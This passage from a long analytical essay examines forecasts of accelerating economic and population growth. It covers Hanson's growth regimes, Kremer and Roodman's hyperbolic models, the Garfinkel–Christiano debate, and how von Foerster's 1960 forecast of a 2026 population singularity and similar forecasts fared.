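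There have been two transitions, to farming and to industry, in about 12,000 years. At that rate per year, the expected number per century is 2/120, or 0.017, so the chance of a transition in the next hundred years is about 1.7%.

Another way to estimate the chance of a transition is to count doublings of output. The three regimes in the May 2000 table added 8.9, 7.6 and 9.2 doublings, about 26 in all, with two transitions between them. That is 2/26, or 0.077, transitions per doubling. At 3% growth, output doubles about 4.3 times in a century, so the expected number of transitions in a century is 0.33, and the chance of at least one is about 28%.

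Counting by doublings gives a chance about 17 times as large as counting by calendar time, though both use the same two transitions. The 26 doublings go back two million years, while the calendar count starts only 12,000 years ago, just as farming was beginning, which makes transitions look far more frequent. If the calendar count also covered two million years, it would give a chance of 0.01% a century, and the gap would be wider still.

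Counting in doublings is attractive because far less happened in a century of farming, which contained about a ninth of a doubling, than in the twentieth century, which contained several. Hanson gave two reasons why the size of the economy might matter. A new regime may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or the number of chances to discover one may grow with the economy. Paul Christiano, who prefers a smoothly accelerating curve to a series of regimes, also recommends forecasting in doublings. In *Hyperbolic growth* he suggests that someone in the distant past could have estimated the date of the industrial revolution fairly well by predicting that it was "a few doublings" away.

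Neither of Hanson's reasons quite supports a constant chance of transition per doubling, though. If opportunities for discovery grow with the economy, each doubling within a regime should bring twice as many as the one before. The odds of a transition would then rise steeply towards the end of a regime, and it would be more surprising that the industrial regime has already gone through more doublings than either earlier regime without a transition to faster growth.

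The 28% probability depends on the assumed growth rate. At 2% growth, a century contains only 2.9 doublings, and the probability falls to about 20%. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only two events in 26 doublings. For a century of 3% growth, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 69%.

### Hanson's defence of a weak forecast

Hanson never claimed that the evidence was strong. In the March 2000 draft he called his data "questionable" and the model "vastly oversimplified", but he thought that if anything like the forecast was plausible, the subject deserved more study. In May he added that people might dismiss the forecast as too fantastic, but that similar forecasts before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. That is a fair answer to anyone who rejects a two-week doubling time only because it sounds absurd, but it does not make the forecast more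 likely to be right, since most predictions that sound absurd are wrong.

The better defence is that the alternatives rest on weak evidence too. Assuming that growth will stay near 3% for the next few centuries means extrapolating from part of a single regime, which Christiano considers more speculative than extrapolating from the longer record. A rough outside view (a forecast from the record of similar past cases) at least allows for another change of regime. Holden Karnofsky takes much the same position in Cold Takes, where he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess even though he sees no very strong reason why growth regimes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed.

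Davidson makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on Hanson's dates or speeds. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons that economists only partly understand, so a forecaster who distrusts every detailed model should still give some probability to explosive growth. Small samples do little to weaken this argument because it includes no estimate of that probability. Its weakness is that 1.7% and 28% both count as "some probability", though people would reasonably plan for them very differently.

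More evidence about the earlier transitions could narrow the range. Hanson proposes one test on Overcoming Bias, arguing that if his model is right, the change from foraging to farming should have been about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth accelerating gradually from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. He cites as support the discovery of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. Both finds suggest that new ways of life developed over a long period, but neither measures how fast population or output was growing. His own fit of May 2000 also conflicts with a smooth change, since it shows farming taking over within a few thousand years, a much sharper transition than the one to industry.

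## Does one accelerating curve describe the record better than steps?

Hanson's model divides history into regimes. The rival description is a single regime in which growth constantly accelerates because a larger population grows faster, and the farming and industrial revolutions are periods when growth accelerated unusually fast. Edward Deevey's 1960 graph of world population, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, fits both descriptions. It shows three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry, but Roodman points out that the waves rise along a roughly straight line, which on those scales indicates hyperbolic growth.

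### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer set out the best-known theory behind the single curve. He combined Malthus's claim that better technology leads to more people, not richer ones, with the claim that more people produce more ideas. Twice as many people should make about twice as many discoveries. Each discovery should also be worth as much per person as before, because everyone can use a better way of ploughing a field, even though the field itself can feed only so many families.

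A simple version of the theory takes three steps. Suppose that output is

Y = A·P^(2/3)

where A is the level of technology and P is population. The amount of land is fixed, so doubling the number of people raises output by only 59%. Income per person is then A/P^(1/3). If income always returns to subsistence, P must rise in proportion to A³, and a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people. Finally, suppose that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, k·P. Population then grows at a rate of 3k·P. That is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent B of 1.

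Growth can be hyperbolic even if ideas get harder to find. If each person's discoveries add a fixed amount to A, not a fixed percentage, technology improves at a rate of k·P/A. Because A rises in proportion to P^(1/3), population growth is then proportional to P^(2/3). B falls from 1 to 2/3, but the equation still reaches infinity at a finite date. Not every theory in which population and technology speed each other's growth has such a singularity. Kremer adapted his model from a 1988 one by Ronald Lee, in which growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a finite date.

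Kremer tested the theory on world population figures going back a million years, taken from Deevey and from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. For each interval, he compared the average growth rate with the starting population. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22 (standard error 0.11), and another version gave 1.03. AI Impacts finds much the same pattern in De Long's series, where growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

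### Adding chance to the curve

A lucky decade in a hyperbolic economy has lasting effects. It leaves the economy larger, so the next decade's growth is faster too. Kremer's method ignores this, because it treats the error in each interval as a separate departure from a fixed curve. Roodman built a model in which the shocks carry forward:

change in Y = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) × time + random shocks

The first term is hyperbolic growth, and δ is a rate of decay or growth that stays constant regardless of the economy's size. Shocks arrive at every moment and get larger as the economy grows. Roodman chose the formula for their size partly because it makes the mathematics solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misstate how random history has been.

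Y becomes infinite when Y^(−B) reaches zero. Shocks and decay make Y^(−B) wander towards zero instead of falling in a straight line, so each simulated history reaches zero at a different date or never does. By the median date, Y has become infinite in half of the simulated histories.

| Series fitted | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
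| World output since 1 million BCE, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output since 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly figures after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |
| World income per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | by 6600 BCE |
| French income per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | by 6600 BCE |

Roodman mildly prefers the third row because it leaves out the time before people had language, when ideas must have spread very differently, and because it uses figures ten years apart, which reduces the influence of booms and recessions. The date's standard error of 8 years, like the 0.05 for B, measures only how precisely the data determine the numbers in the equation, assuming the equation is right.

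Roodman's estimate of the chance that an economy never takes off depends heavily on the starting date. In the fit that begins a million years ago, an economy of that time has a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Roodman plotted 99 simulated histories, and only one exploded within a quarter of a million years. In his preferred fit, an economy starting in 10,000 BCE has less than one chance in a billion of never exploding. He suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, or that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". A model with only one variable cannot represent the Malthusian balance that kept population and income fairly stable for so long.

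### The growth that the dates require

The formula for the time left before a singularity, 1/(B × g₀), also works backwards. If we know B and the date, the simple equation gives the growth rate needed today:

g₀ = 1/(B × time left)

For a singularity in 2047, 28 years after Roodman's data end, output in 2019 would have to be growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, a rate that doubles it every 11 years. Output actually took 19 years to double in the period ending in 2019, growing 3.7% a year, so the forecast starts from nearly twice the actual growth rate. The 2041 date requires 7.2% and the 2060 date 4.7%.

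The date for population passes this check much more easily. With B at about 0.5, a singularity in 2175 requires population growth of roughly 1.3% a year, and the actual rate is about 1%. Roodman attributes the late date to the worldwide fall in fertility, which shows up directly in the population figures.

In one of Roodman's robustness checks, ending his output series in 2000 gave a median singularity date of 2031, which was 31 years away. With data up to 2019, the median date was 2047, or 28 years away, so the singularity came only three years closer in 19 years. De Long's output figures, also ending in 2000, gave a median date of 2022.

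### Where the curve misses

Overall, the preferred fit looks very good. Most of the actual figures for world output fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. To test the fit more closely, Roodman compared each figure with the range the model predicted from the previous figure. If the model is right, some figures should fall high in their ranges and some low, in no particular order.

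Instead, he found long runs in the same direction. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher in their predicted ranges, and those from 1960 onwards are progressively lower. The pattern is even clearer when he predicts each figure using only earlier data. Growth during the industrial revolution was therefore faster than the curve allows, and recent growth has been slower.

The second miss is large. World output has doubled about three times since 1960. With B = 0.55, each doubling should multiply the growth rate by 1.46, so the rate should have roughly tripled, but it fell.

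The fits to income per person fail completely. Income hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose sharply, and an equation that can produce such a sudden rise has difficulty producing the long period of little change before it. In the typical simulation, income becomes infinite by 6600 BCE, before most of the world had taken up farming. Roodman had warned that the model suits total output better, since people invest output, not income per person, in future growth. The failure also suggests that total output looks so smooth because it combines a slow rise in population, which accounts for nearly all the growth before 1800, with a sudden rise in income per person since then.

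### The case for separate jumps

Roodman's statistical test firmly rejects constant growth throughout history, but few people believe growth was constant. The more serious alternative to the accelerating curve is a growth rate that stepped up once or twice and was otherwise fairly steady. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compared the two in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found "very little empirical support" for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century.

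An accelerating curve can easily seem to fit growth that actually came in steps. An economy might grow 100-fold at 0.05% a year, which takes about 9,200 years, and then another 100-fold at 2% a year, which takes about 230. The growth rate is constant within each period. But the economy is typically 100 times larger in the second period and grows 40 times as fast, and since 100^0.8 is about 40, a hyperbolic curve fitted to both periods would have a B of about 0.8. We should therefore expect a positive B for the whole record whether growth accelerated along one curve or in steps.

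The two views differ about growth before industry. Kremer's theory predicts that growth was already accelerating through the farming era as population rose. When Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures up to 1700, the confidence interval for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which would mean steady exponential growth.

He puts little weight on this result because the figures are so poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. So he also looked at population estimates based on radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists date remains such as charcoal and bones, count how many come from each period, and treat more remains as a sign of more people. They also try to correct for the loss of older material.

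In many regions, these estimates show a burst of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, followed by a long period of flat or falling population. The archaeologists usually attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Averaged over the few thousand years around the burst, growth was often about as fast as world growth is usually estimated to have been between 1 and 1500 CE. If that is right, growth may have been no faster in the later farming era than in the earlier one, which would remove the main evidence for acceleration before industry.

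Garfinkel took these patterns from published graphs and did not run his own statistical analysis. He gave a probability of about one in three that the radiocarbon evidence is almost useless for choosing between the two views.

His other reason for favouring jumps is that the eras seem to have grown in different ways. Foragers who move around can't accumulate much capital. Farmers can clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals, but they depend on plants and muscles for energy. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research. Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters describes all three. On Kremer's theory, growth was faster in 1950 than in 10,000 BCE mainly because there were more people to have ideas, an explanation that leaves out most of what economic historians study.

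### The replies

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had spent too much effort on whether B equals 1, since the equation reaches infinity for any B above 0 and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. It changes how to read his pre-industrial interval of −0.2 to 0.5, which is strong evidence against Kremer's estimate but hardly any against Roodman's estimate of about 0.5 for population. The early data are too weak to distinguish a gently accelerating curve from no acceleration.

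Roodman also complained that the case for steps did not specify the random errors explicitly. Without that, nobody can calculate how probable the data are under each view, and almost any curve can fit if the errors can take any shape. But he thought it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. When he fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of an economy as large as the actual one in 1820. That result is mildly surprising if growth follows a single curve, but it is far from enough to refute that view.

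Christiano defended continuous acceleration more fully in his reply to Garfinkel, starting with its simplicity. A model with three steady regimes needs three growth rates and two dates of change, plus more numbers to describe shocks, whereas Roodman's needs four numbers in all. Christiano thinks the extra numbers do not improve the fit enough to justify them. In the centuries since 1500, where the data are best, growth kept speeding up for hundreds of years, which is inconsistent with a switch between two steady rates.

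Garfinkel answered that a transition could take several centuries and need not follow a simple formula. The period also began with an unusual event, when maize and potatoes from the Americas reached the Old World and probably raised its population. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the step theory harder to test, because the best data we have cannot count against the theory if a step may last 300 years and have any shape.

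Christiano largely accepted that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are unreliable, and he showed that the evidence for slower growth before then depends heavily on them. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 and had grown at the same pace since 10,000 BCE, it would have risen about 13,000-fold before the year 1. The usual estimate is 42-fold, so growth must have been slower before then. But if population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise, which is not absurd given the errors in the early figures. Christiano concluded that the curve had lost one data point in its favor, and that this should make everyone less certain without making steps more likely.

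He was less willing to accept the radiocarbon evidence. People who settle and start to farm leave different kinds of remains, so the number of dated finds could change without a matching change in population. The bursts also happened at different times in different places. In most cases the region already had some farming, and nobody had explained why growth took off when it did. Christiano had fitted curves to simulated economies that accelerate continuously but with large shocks, and found their histories often looked like two regimes joined together.

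The two men also disagreed about what could make growth speed up suddenly. Christiano could see how farming might do it. If people both find and grow food, and only the amount they grow is increasing, growth in the total rises sharply once the farmed share becomes large. He knew of no equally convincing story for industry. Garfinkel had listed seven ways in which industrial economies differ from earlier ones, but Christiano objected that seven causes changing at different times would produce gradual acceleration. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, because some caused others. He cited Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then kept growth going.

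Garfinkel called the accelerating curve and the steps at least comparably plausible. Holden Karnofsky, whose own argument relies on feedback between people and ideas, describes the record in Cold Takes as a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration. That description seems about right for the farming era. Between 1500 and 1960, continuous acceleration fits the data better than a switch between constant growth rates, but since 1960 constant growth has fit better than the curve.

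### Another acceleration, or the end of the pattern?

The step theory also allows for faster growth in future, because growth that has jumped twice may jump again. Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced by the theory could reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate has no time limit, so it is compatible with the much lower chances per century that calculations like Hanson's give. Steady growth since 1960 is only weak evidence against another jump, because the step theory predicts steady growth between jumps.

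Steady growth is harder to reconcile with a single accelerating curve than with steps. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020. The doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that points to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. The ancient data make the line longer but add almost no support for that date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the singularity. From 5000 BCE, a singularity in 2020 is about 7,020 years away and one in 2100 is about 7,100, a difference of about 1%, and the errors in the ancient figures are far larger than that. The date therefore depends on the most recent points, which no longer fall on the line.

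Kremer's theory suggests a reason for the departure. Growth accelerates only if extra output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. That happened for most of history, but between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 to 2.47 while the world grew much richer. Roodman's equation for world output has no separate term for population, so its projections continue as if extra output still led to more people.

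That makes a permanent end to the pattern plausible, but it doesn't prove one. Roodman points out that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth should stay constant. The standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that something outside the model, such as technology, grows steadily. Population growth is the most natural candidate, yet in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at around 1.7%. He therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries is a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration.

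Christiano's forecast is looser. He gives each doubling of output a significant chance of bringing acceleration, though somewhat less now because growth has been slowing for decades. On whether acceleration will come soon, he says "maybe, maybe not". Doubts about the ancient data don't undermine a forecast that vague, but a median date of 2047 requires both the old feedback and a growth rate that the world economy does not have.

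## What became of earlier extrapolations that gave a date?

People have been using hyperbolic curves to predict dates since at least 1960, and the best-known of those dates has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published on the day, cited a United Nations estimate of about 8.2 billion people in 2024. The equation had nevertheless matched the real population quite closely for more than thirty years.

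### The 1960 forecast

Heinz von Foerster worked on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and his co-authors were two of his students. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students thought people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster.

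To test this idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. In the notation used for output, this is a scale exponent B of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in line with population. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years. The choice of a particular day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

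The forecast was also conditional. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on that date if it grows as it had in the previous two thousand years. The authors wanted people to prevent this by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Otherwise, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

It is unclear how serious they were. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found from von Foerster's papers that an early version had people choking to death instead. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article vigorously against its critics, and never wrote about human population again. But whatever he intended, the equation makes definite predictions that we can check.

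### How the equation performed

For the start of 2000, τ is 26.87. Raised to the power 0.99, that is 26.0, and 179 billion divided by 26.0 is 6.9 billion. The table gives the same calculation for other years, next to rounded UN estimates.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error | Growth rate in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −12% | 1.9% |
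| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | −7% | 2.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −5% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +11% | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +240% | 14.4% |

An error of 12% or less over four decades is respectable for an equation with three fitted numbers. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than those of many demographers. Harold Dorn, a critic of the equation, was wrong to predict in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026).

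Writers disagree about when the forecast failed. MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population began to fall behind it around 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

Both dates make sense once we separate the size of the population from its growth rate. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the UN's dates for the third, fourth, fifth and sixth billion as 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999. From these we can calculate the average growth rate in each interval and compare it with the equation's.

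| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth in the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974 to 1987 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 to 1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Population grew faster than the equation predicted until about the mid-1970s, and more slowly afterwards. By the mid-1970s the equation's figure was 12% too low, and it didn't catch up with the actual population until the early 1990s. The forecast therefore looked most accurate about twenty years after the growth rate had begun to move in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Anyone who compared only the totals between 1974 and 1990 would have thought the equation was becoming more accurate, although it was already overestimating growth.

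The equation's later predictions were physically impossible. Demographers objected at the time that a population can't double faster than the nine months of a pregnancy. Each doubling in the equation takes about half the time left before the predicted date, so it doesn't break that limit until mid-2025. The number of women who can give birth is a more realistic limit, and it applies much sooner. The equation gives growth of 14% a year for 2020, which requires more than 140 births a year for every 1,000 people. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population, so more than half of them would have had to give birth every year.

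### Why it failed

The growth rate fell because people chose to have fewer children, not because they reached a limit on how many they could have. The Malthusian link between more food and more children broke in the twentieth century. As countries became richer, parents had smaller families, and this change eventually spread across most of the world. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. In its early stages, death rates fall before birth rates, which is why population was growing unusually fast around 1960.

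In comments to Popular Science, reported in the Slovenian news article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was right at the time but was about to stop being right. The population growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it then. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. This is about the cut von Foerster and his co-authors asked for, but it happened without the worldwide control mechanism, or "peoplo-stat", they had imagined.

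Updating the forecast while growth was still fast would not have helped. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) describes a mid-1970s calculation that put the singularity about 54 years after 1972, which is again 2026. The two dates agree because the time left is 1/(B × g₀), where g₀ is the growth rate at the time of the forecast. With B close to 1, 54 years corresponds to growth of about 1.9% a year, which was near the true rate. Today's growth rate of about 1% gives roughly 100 years, so in the half century since the 1970s calculation, the predicted date has moved about a century later.

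### Hyperbolic growth from 1700 to 2000

The original paper claimed that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the curve would have been reliable for over a thousand years before it failed.

However, the equation fits the early figures much less well than the recent ones. For 1700 it gives 580 million people, close to McEvedy and Jones's 603 million. For 1 CE it gives 95 million, while McEvedy and Jones give 168 million and Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million. Population must have grown more slowly between 1 CE and 1700 than the equation implies.

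In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. To find where the hyperbola begins and ends, he plotted one divided by the population, which gives a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity if B is 1. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, they bend away from it.

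Yakovenko found that the population followed a separate, slower curve before 1700. It grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, and its growth accelerated gently after that. Extended forward, this curve reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the annual increase in population rose to about four times what the earlier curve implied, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* similarly finds that von Foerster's equation works best for the first 290 years of the industrial era.

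A forecaster in 1700 who fitted Yakovenko's earlier curve would therefore have been wrong by about 1,100 years, which is close to the error Hanson's method gives for a forecaster in the farming era. Yakovenko's early data come from HYDE, whose ancient figures are too uncertain to establish the exact shape of growth before 1700. But they don't support the claim about Charlemagne. The precise forecasts became possible only after industrial growth had started, and they stopped working within about three centuries.

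Yakovenko also made a dated forecast of his own. Since population can't be infinite, he replaced the hyperbola with a curve that has a peak:

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the curve is almost the same hyperbola. In 2030 the first term is zero, so N is 263 billion divided by 32, or 8.2 billion. The curve fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well. It predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

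This forecast already looks doubtful. The World Bank series that Yakovenko used stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and would reach his maximum with only 2% more growth, which takes a little over two years at about 1% a year. His predicted decline is even harder to believe. He has population falling by 2.4 billion in 32 years, or 75 million people a year. Only about 60 million people now die each year, so at that number of deaths population would not fall as fast as he predicts even if nobody had another child.

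Yakovenko's evidence that hyperbolic growth has ended is much stronger than his forecast of what comes next. His curve makes population decline as quickly as it rose, but nothing about births or deaths determines that. He borrowed the curve's form from quantum physics, where it describes two quantities that approach each other and then move apart. He accepts that the population peak could come a decade or two later without affecting his main findings, and the UN expects it in the mid-2080s.

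An earlier physicist, Sergei Kapitza, also modified the hyperbola so that population levels off instead of becoming infinite. In 1996 he predicted that the number of people added each year would peak around 2007. According to Yakovenko, he later moved the date to 2000, but the peak had already passed by that year.

### Different dates from the same data

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had studied sudden failures in materials and stock market crashes, thought that population and economic output were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They used UN population figures, De Long's estimates of world output, and share prices going back as far as 1790.

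They found that a steeper exponent can offset a later singularity, so many different curves fitted almost equally well, with differences too small to choose between them. Curves with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the acceleration, though the later dates fitted recent data better and early data worse. When they used a computer to estimate the date from population data, the result was 2078.

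Johansen and Sornette then added waves to the curve to represent the irregular spurts in the historical figures. Each wave is shorter than the one before it by the same factor as the singularity approaches. With the waves, the best fit for population gave a date of 2056, and another solution gave 2079. To test the result, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out a few points at the beginning or the end. Seven of the eight agreed well enough to give 2052 ± 10.

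The exception was the version that ended in 1970, which gave a significantly different result. That is a serious weakness, because their own data show population growth at its fastest around 1970. A forecaster working then, while growth was still accelerating, would not have obtained the date that they regarded as well constrained thirty years later. A good fit is also less impressive because the waves make the curve more flexible. Adding the waves reduced the typical error by a factor of about four, but it required three more parameters, and the series had few data points.

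The dates from Hanson's attempts with world output disagreed even more. He first fitted a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004, then discarded it and settled on his sequence of growth regimes. According to Johansen and Sornette, he also plotted output against the time remaining until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line.

| Forecast | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population to the 1950s | 2026 ± 5.5 |
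| Hanson's discarded hyperbola | World output | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population to 1998 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Yakovenko, before adding a peak | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

The margins of error in the table, like the standard error on Roodman's date of 2047, are valid only if the chosen equation is correct. They do not include the possibility that the relationship between population and growth would change, as it did.

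Johansen and Sornette's separate curve for the Dow Jones index of US shares implied a level of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, so that forecast was only slightly early. But to reach 100,000 on time, the index would then have had to almost triple in about five years. As with population, the curve came close while it required only moderately fast growth, and the stronger test was the faster growth it required later.

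Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity, because friction and finite size smooth it out. For example, a spinning coin wobbles faster and faster as it settles, until friction stops it abruptly. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition to a new regime, about 80 years before the calculated date.

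Their general point is correct, but it makes the forecast very hard to refute. Continued acceleration would have supported the curve, and they counted slower growth as support too. The possible new regimes they discuss include a collapse, a stable society with less interest in material wealth, and renewed acceleration after people settle other planets. A date that could mark the start of any of these tells us little about whether growth will be faster or slower afterwards.

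### Milestones in evolution and technology

Some writers have extrapolated from a longer history than that of world population. They list milestones in life and technology, such as the first cells, the first mammals, farming, printing and computers, and measure the gaps between them. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the previous one, the milestones converge on a particular date, just as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth.

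Ray Kurzweil used lists of this kind as evidence that the pace of change has been accelerating for billions of years. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate series that begins with the origin of life. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term social change, fitted hyperbolas to both series and got dates of 2029 for Kurzweil's and 2027 for Panov's, both close to von Foerster's.

Johansen and Sornette report a shorter series by Nottale, Chaline and Grou, made up of fourteen economic crises in Western civilization from 6500 BCE to 1975. The time remaining until the singularity shrinks by a factor of 1.32 from one crisis to the next, which puts the singularity in 2080, give or take 30 years. The statistical result looks very strong, with a probability far below one in ten thousand that the pattern arose by chance.

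The arithmetic is less convincing. If the singularity comes in 2080, the first crisis came 8,580 years before it and the last came 105 years before it. The first interval is about 82 times the last, which is roughly 16 steps of 1.32. But the 14 listed crises have only 13 gaps between them, so the pattern fits only if about three crises are missing from the list.

The same rule puts the next two crises around 2000 and 2020. Share prices crashed in 2000 and the pandemic arrived in 2020, but the financial crisis of 2008, which most people would list among the major economic crises, fits neither date. With enough events to choose from, we can usually find one near a predicted date and leave out those that don't fit.

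The main objection to all these series is that recent events are easier to list. We remember many changes from the past century, fewer from the one before, and only the largest from ten thousand years ago. Suppose someone therefore lists events from 10,000, 3,200, 1,000, 320, 100, 32 and 10 years ago. Each gap is about a third of the previous one, and the gaps shrink to nothing on the day the list is made, so a scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500.

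According to Johansen and Sornette, Kapitza took historical epochs from an encyclopedia and found them about equally spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. We can't tell from the epochs alone whether history is accelerating or encyclopedias just divide recent history more finely.

Using several lists doesn't solve the problem, because their compilers all look back from roughly the same moment and learn about the past from similar books. The close agreement with von Foerster's date is therefore weak evidence. His population figures are rough, but they at least estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on what historians find interesting.

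The physicist Theodore Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil drew on, doubted that the milestones pointed to a singularity. He tried to make their selection less subjective by combining lists from thirteen sources. He treated each milestone as an equal step in complexity, so shorter gaps meant faster change. An exponential curve fitted the result, but so did an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Modis preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had peaked by about 2000 and that later milestones would be further apart.

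In its first half, an S-curve looks much like an exponential, and its ceiling is hard to estimate. The milestones alone therefore can't show whether Modis's preference is right. Korotayev thought the hyperbolas fitted almost perfectly, but he also expected the pace of change to slow after the late 2020s. Three people working with largely overlapping material reached opposite conclusions about the future because a list of past events doesn't determine what happens once the gaps between them become too short for the trend to continue.

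### Could the old pattern return?

Scott Alexander argued in his 2019 Slate Star Codex essay on the cancelled singularity that the failure of von Foerster's forecast need not mean that growth will never accelerate again. The essay grew out of a conversation with Paul Christiano. Like Kremer, Alexander explained the long acceleration as a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas allowed the population to grow further.

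The loop broke when richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. Industry partly made up for this by building machines that did people's work. But machines such as tractors did not invent anything, so adding machines did not lead to more ideas as adding people had. Some of the extra output paid for education and research, and a growing share of people became researchers. Alexander thought this was enough to sustain growth but not to keep it accelerating.

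Unlike the fitted curves, Alexander's explanation accounts for both the success of the 1960 equation and its failure. Von Foerster's equation models only the number of people. It works as long as more output leads to more people, but it doesn't account for the end of that relationship. Alexander's explanation also implies that a country should leave the curve when its demographic transition begins. He finds some support in Britain, where hyperbolic growth faded by about 1900, some sixty years earlier than in the world as a whole.

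The British evidence is weak, however. Plague kept the population down for centuries before 1650, so Alexander has only about two hundred years in which to see a hyperbola, and he calls his argument speculative. He also claims that economists in ancient Egypt, Rome or medieval Burgundy could all have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Yakovenko's curve for population before 1700 is evidence against this, since it reaches infinity in 3130. The loop could still have been real, but it probably sped up too irregularly for anyone to predict a date from it.

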